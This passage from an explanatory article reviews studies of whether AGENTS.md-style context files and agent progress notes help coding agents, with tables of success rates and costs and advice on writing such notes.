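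Memory may help more as models improve. According to the blog monkfrom.earth, the same memory helped Fable 5, released in June 2026, three times as much as it helped an older model. But the blog describes the older model's gain as very small, so Fable 5's gain may also be small. Fable 5 may have gained more because it writes better notes or because it makes better use of equally good ones. Researchers could find out by giving each model the other's notes.

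The tests on search tasks probably overstate what memory would add in coding, because a search agent has no repository that keeps its work.

### Files that describe a repository

Researchers use the term "context files" for AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and similar guides to a repository. More than 60,000 public repositories have one. Some people write these files themselves, while others have the agent write them with a built-in command.

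Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether context files help coding agents. They built a benchmark, CtxBench, from 138 tasks in 12 little-known Python repositories whose developers had added a context file. Each agent attempted every task once without the file, once with the developers' file, and once with a file it generated itself. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

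| Model | No file | Model-written file | Developer-written file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2%, $1.15 | 65.2%, $1.33 | 70.3%, $1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2%, $0.38 | 68.1%, $0.57 | 68.1%, $0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3%, $0.18 | 50.7%, $0.20 | 55.8%, $0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7%, $0.13 | 47.1%, $0.15 | 53.6%, $0.15 |

On average, model-written files lowered the share of solved tasks by about 2 percentage points and developer-written files raised it by 2.4, but neither change was statistically significant. Costs rose much more consistently, by an average of 23% with model-written files and 19% with developer-written ones. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, which come from well-known repositories without such files, model-written files raised costs by 20% and lowered the share of solved tasks by half a percentage point.

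The direct comparison favours the developers' files over the models' by about 4 points (p = 0.038). This was one of four such tests, so the difference would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Results also vary a lot between models. Sonnet 4.5 solved 11 fewer tasks with its own file than with none, and Qwen solved 11 more with the developers' file. With a single run per task, some of this variation is certainly noise.

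The paper's claims have become more cautious since it first appeared. gianfree-notes' *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), a reader's summary from February, reports that the files tend to reduce success. The paper's later revision concludes only that the files don't generally improve success, which fits the numbers better.

### Why the files raised the cost

Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear relation between a file's length and the cost of a task, so the extra cost doesn't seem to come mainly from reading the files. The agents followed the instructions in the files, which led them to run more tests, search more and read more files. For example, when a file mentioned the package manager uv, they used it 1.6 times per task, and otherwise they almost never used it. GPT-5.2 also produced 14–22% more reasoning tokens when it had a file.

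Removing the section on testing from the model-written files lowered GPT-5.2's average cost on CtxBench from $0.47 to $0.37, without a significant change in its success. A developer might still want the extra tests, because they can catch faults that a benchmark's tests miss. But a sentence of a dozen words can add thousands of tokens of work if the agent acts on it in every session. So in the earlier calculation of when a note saves more tokens than it uses, R has to include the work the note triggers as well as the tokens needed to read it.

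Overviews of the repository did not help the agents find the right code. The context files did not meaningfully reduce the number of steps any model took before first touching a file that the real fix had changed. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps, partly because it searched for the context file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the text was already in its context window.

In the most informative experiment, researchers deleted a repository's other documentation after the agent had written its context file. The model-written files, which had been useless alongside the documentation, now raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. However, the agent could read the documentation while writing the file, so part of what it saved was other people's knowledge. In a project that never had documentation, the agent would have only the code to work from.

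Stronger models did not write clearly better files. When GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen received files written by GPT-5.2 or Sonnet 4.5, their results improved by 2% on SWE-bench but fell by 3% on CtxBench. Using a stronger model may therefore matter less for writing a description of the code, which any reader can check against the code, than for summarizing work the reader never saw.

### A smaller study with newer models

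Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested coding agents running newer models with no context file, with the whole file in the prompt, and with a set of wiki pages they could open when needed. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, each three times per condition, for a total of 288 runs. The tasks came from three Python repositories.

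| Agent | No context | File in the prompt | Wiki pages on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 of 45 runs passed | 25 of 45 | 25 of 45 |
| Codex | 30 of 51 runs passed | 29 of 51 | 27 of 51 |

Khatri, an independent researcher, estimates that any difference between two conditions is below 10 percentage points for Claude and below 15 for Codex. These limits are less certain than they look because the agents either always passed or always failed most of the tasks. Such tasks show no difference between conditions, even if the file would help on others. Khatri calculates that the study would have missed a true effect of 30 points more than 40% of the time, and that reliably detecting an effect of 10 points would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks.

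Khatri's examination of the failures suggests a reason for the null result. In one task, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a request failed. In another, it knew the rule it had to enforce but connected the check wrongly. Neither agent lacked a fact that a general description of the repository would have supplied. He reran these two tasks in all three conditions with both agents, and the context file never turned a consistent failure into a pass. Claude passed the token task in two of three runs without the file, one with it in the prompt, and none with the wiki pages.

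The files did sometimes change how the agents worked. The context file for opshin, a compiler, warns that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per session without this warning, 2.4 times with the file in the prompt, and 1.7 times when it could open the same text on demand. Its average time fell from 45 minutes to about 34. This is an exploratory result from five tasks, and it did not appear with Codex. But the warning is a convincing explanation, because an agent can't easily tell from the code how long the tests will take.

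Lulla and colleagues had reported that AGENTS.md files make agents faster, with about 29% less running time and 17% fewer output tokens, according to gianfree-notes. Gloaguen and colleagues measured total cost, which includes input text, so a file can shorten the output and still raise the cost. But the agents in Gloaguen and colleagues' study also took more steps, so the different measures alone don't explain the disagreement. The results may also depend on whether a repository's file contains something like the opshin warning or mostly describes the folders.

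### Progress notes compared with context files

Both studies tested context files, which describe a project in general and exist before the task begins, rather than progress files, which record one job as it happens. The agents received a fresh repository and one task that fit in a single session, so there was no earlier work to record. The null results are therefore weak evidence about `claude-progress.txt` or the notes in the compiler project.

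These experiments are better evidence about the parts of an agent's notes that read like a context file. Anthropic's redesigned harness, for example, leaves both a project description and a log. The experiments suggest dropping the description if a developer had to drop one, because a new session can rebuild much of it by looking at the folders. Claude Code's automatic memory similarly skips architecture and file paths.

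A SUMMARY.md that Sonnet 4.5 writes after an hour of work in Devin probably mixes text that repeats the code, such as a list of the functions it added, with information the repository lacks, such as the fact that a server rejects more than ten requests a second. Knowing that limit may save an hour of later work. Gloaguen and colleagues tested whole files and broad categories such as testing and tooling, so no experiment has yet sorted individual statements by whether the repository already contains them. Researchers could do this with existing notes by deleting either the redundant lines or the rest, then running the next task with each version.

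Commands in a progress file need particular care. If an agent writes "run all tests after every change" while working on a difficult bug, later sessions will probably follow the instruction long after the bug is fixed. In a project like opshin, that could add 20 minutes to every edit. If the note also gave the reason, such as the bug the extra tests were meant to catch, a later session could decide to stop running them.
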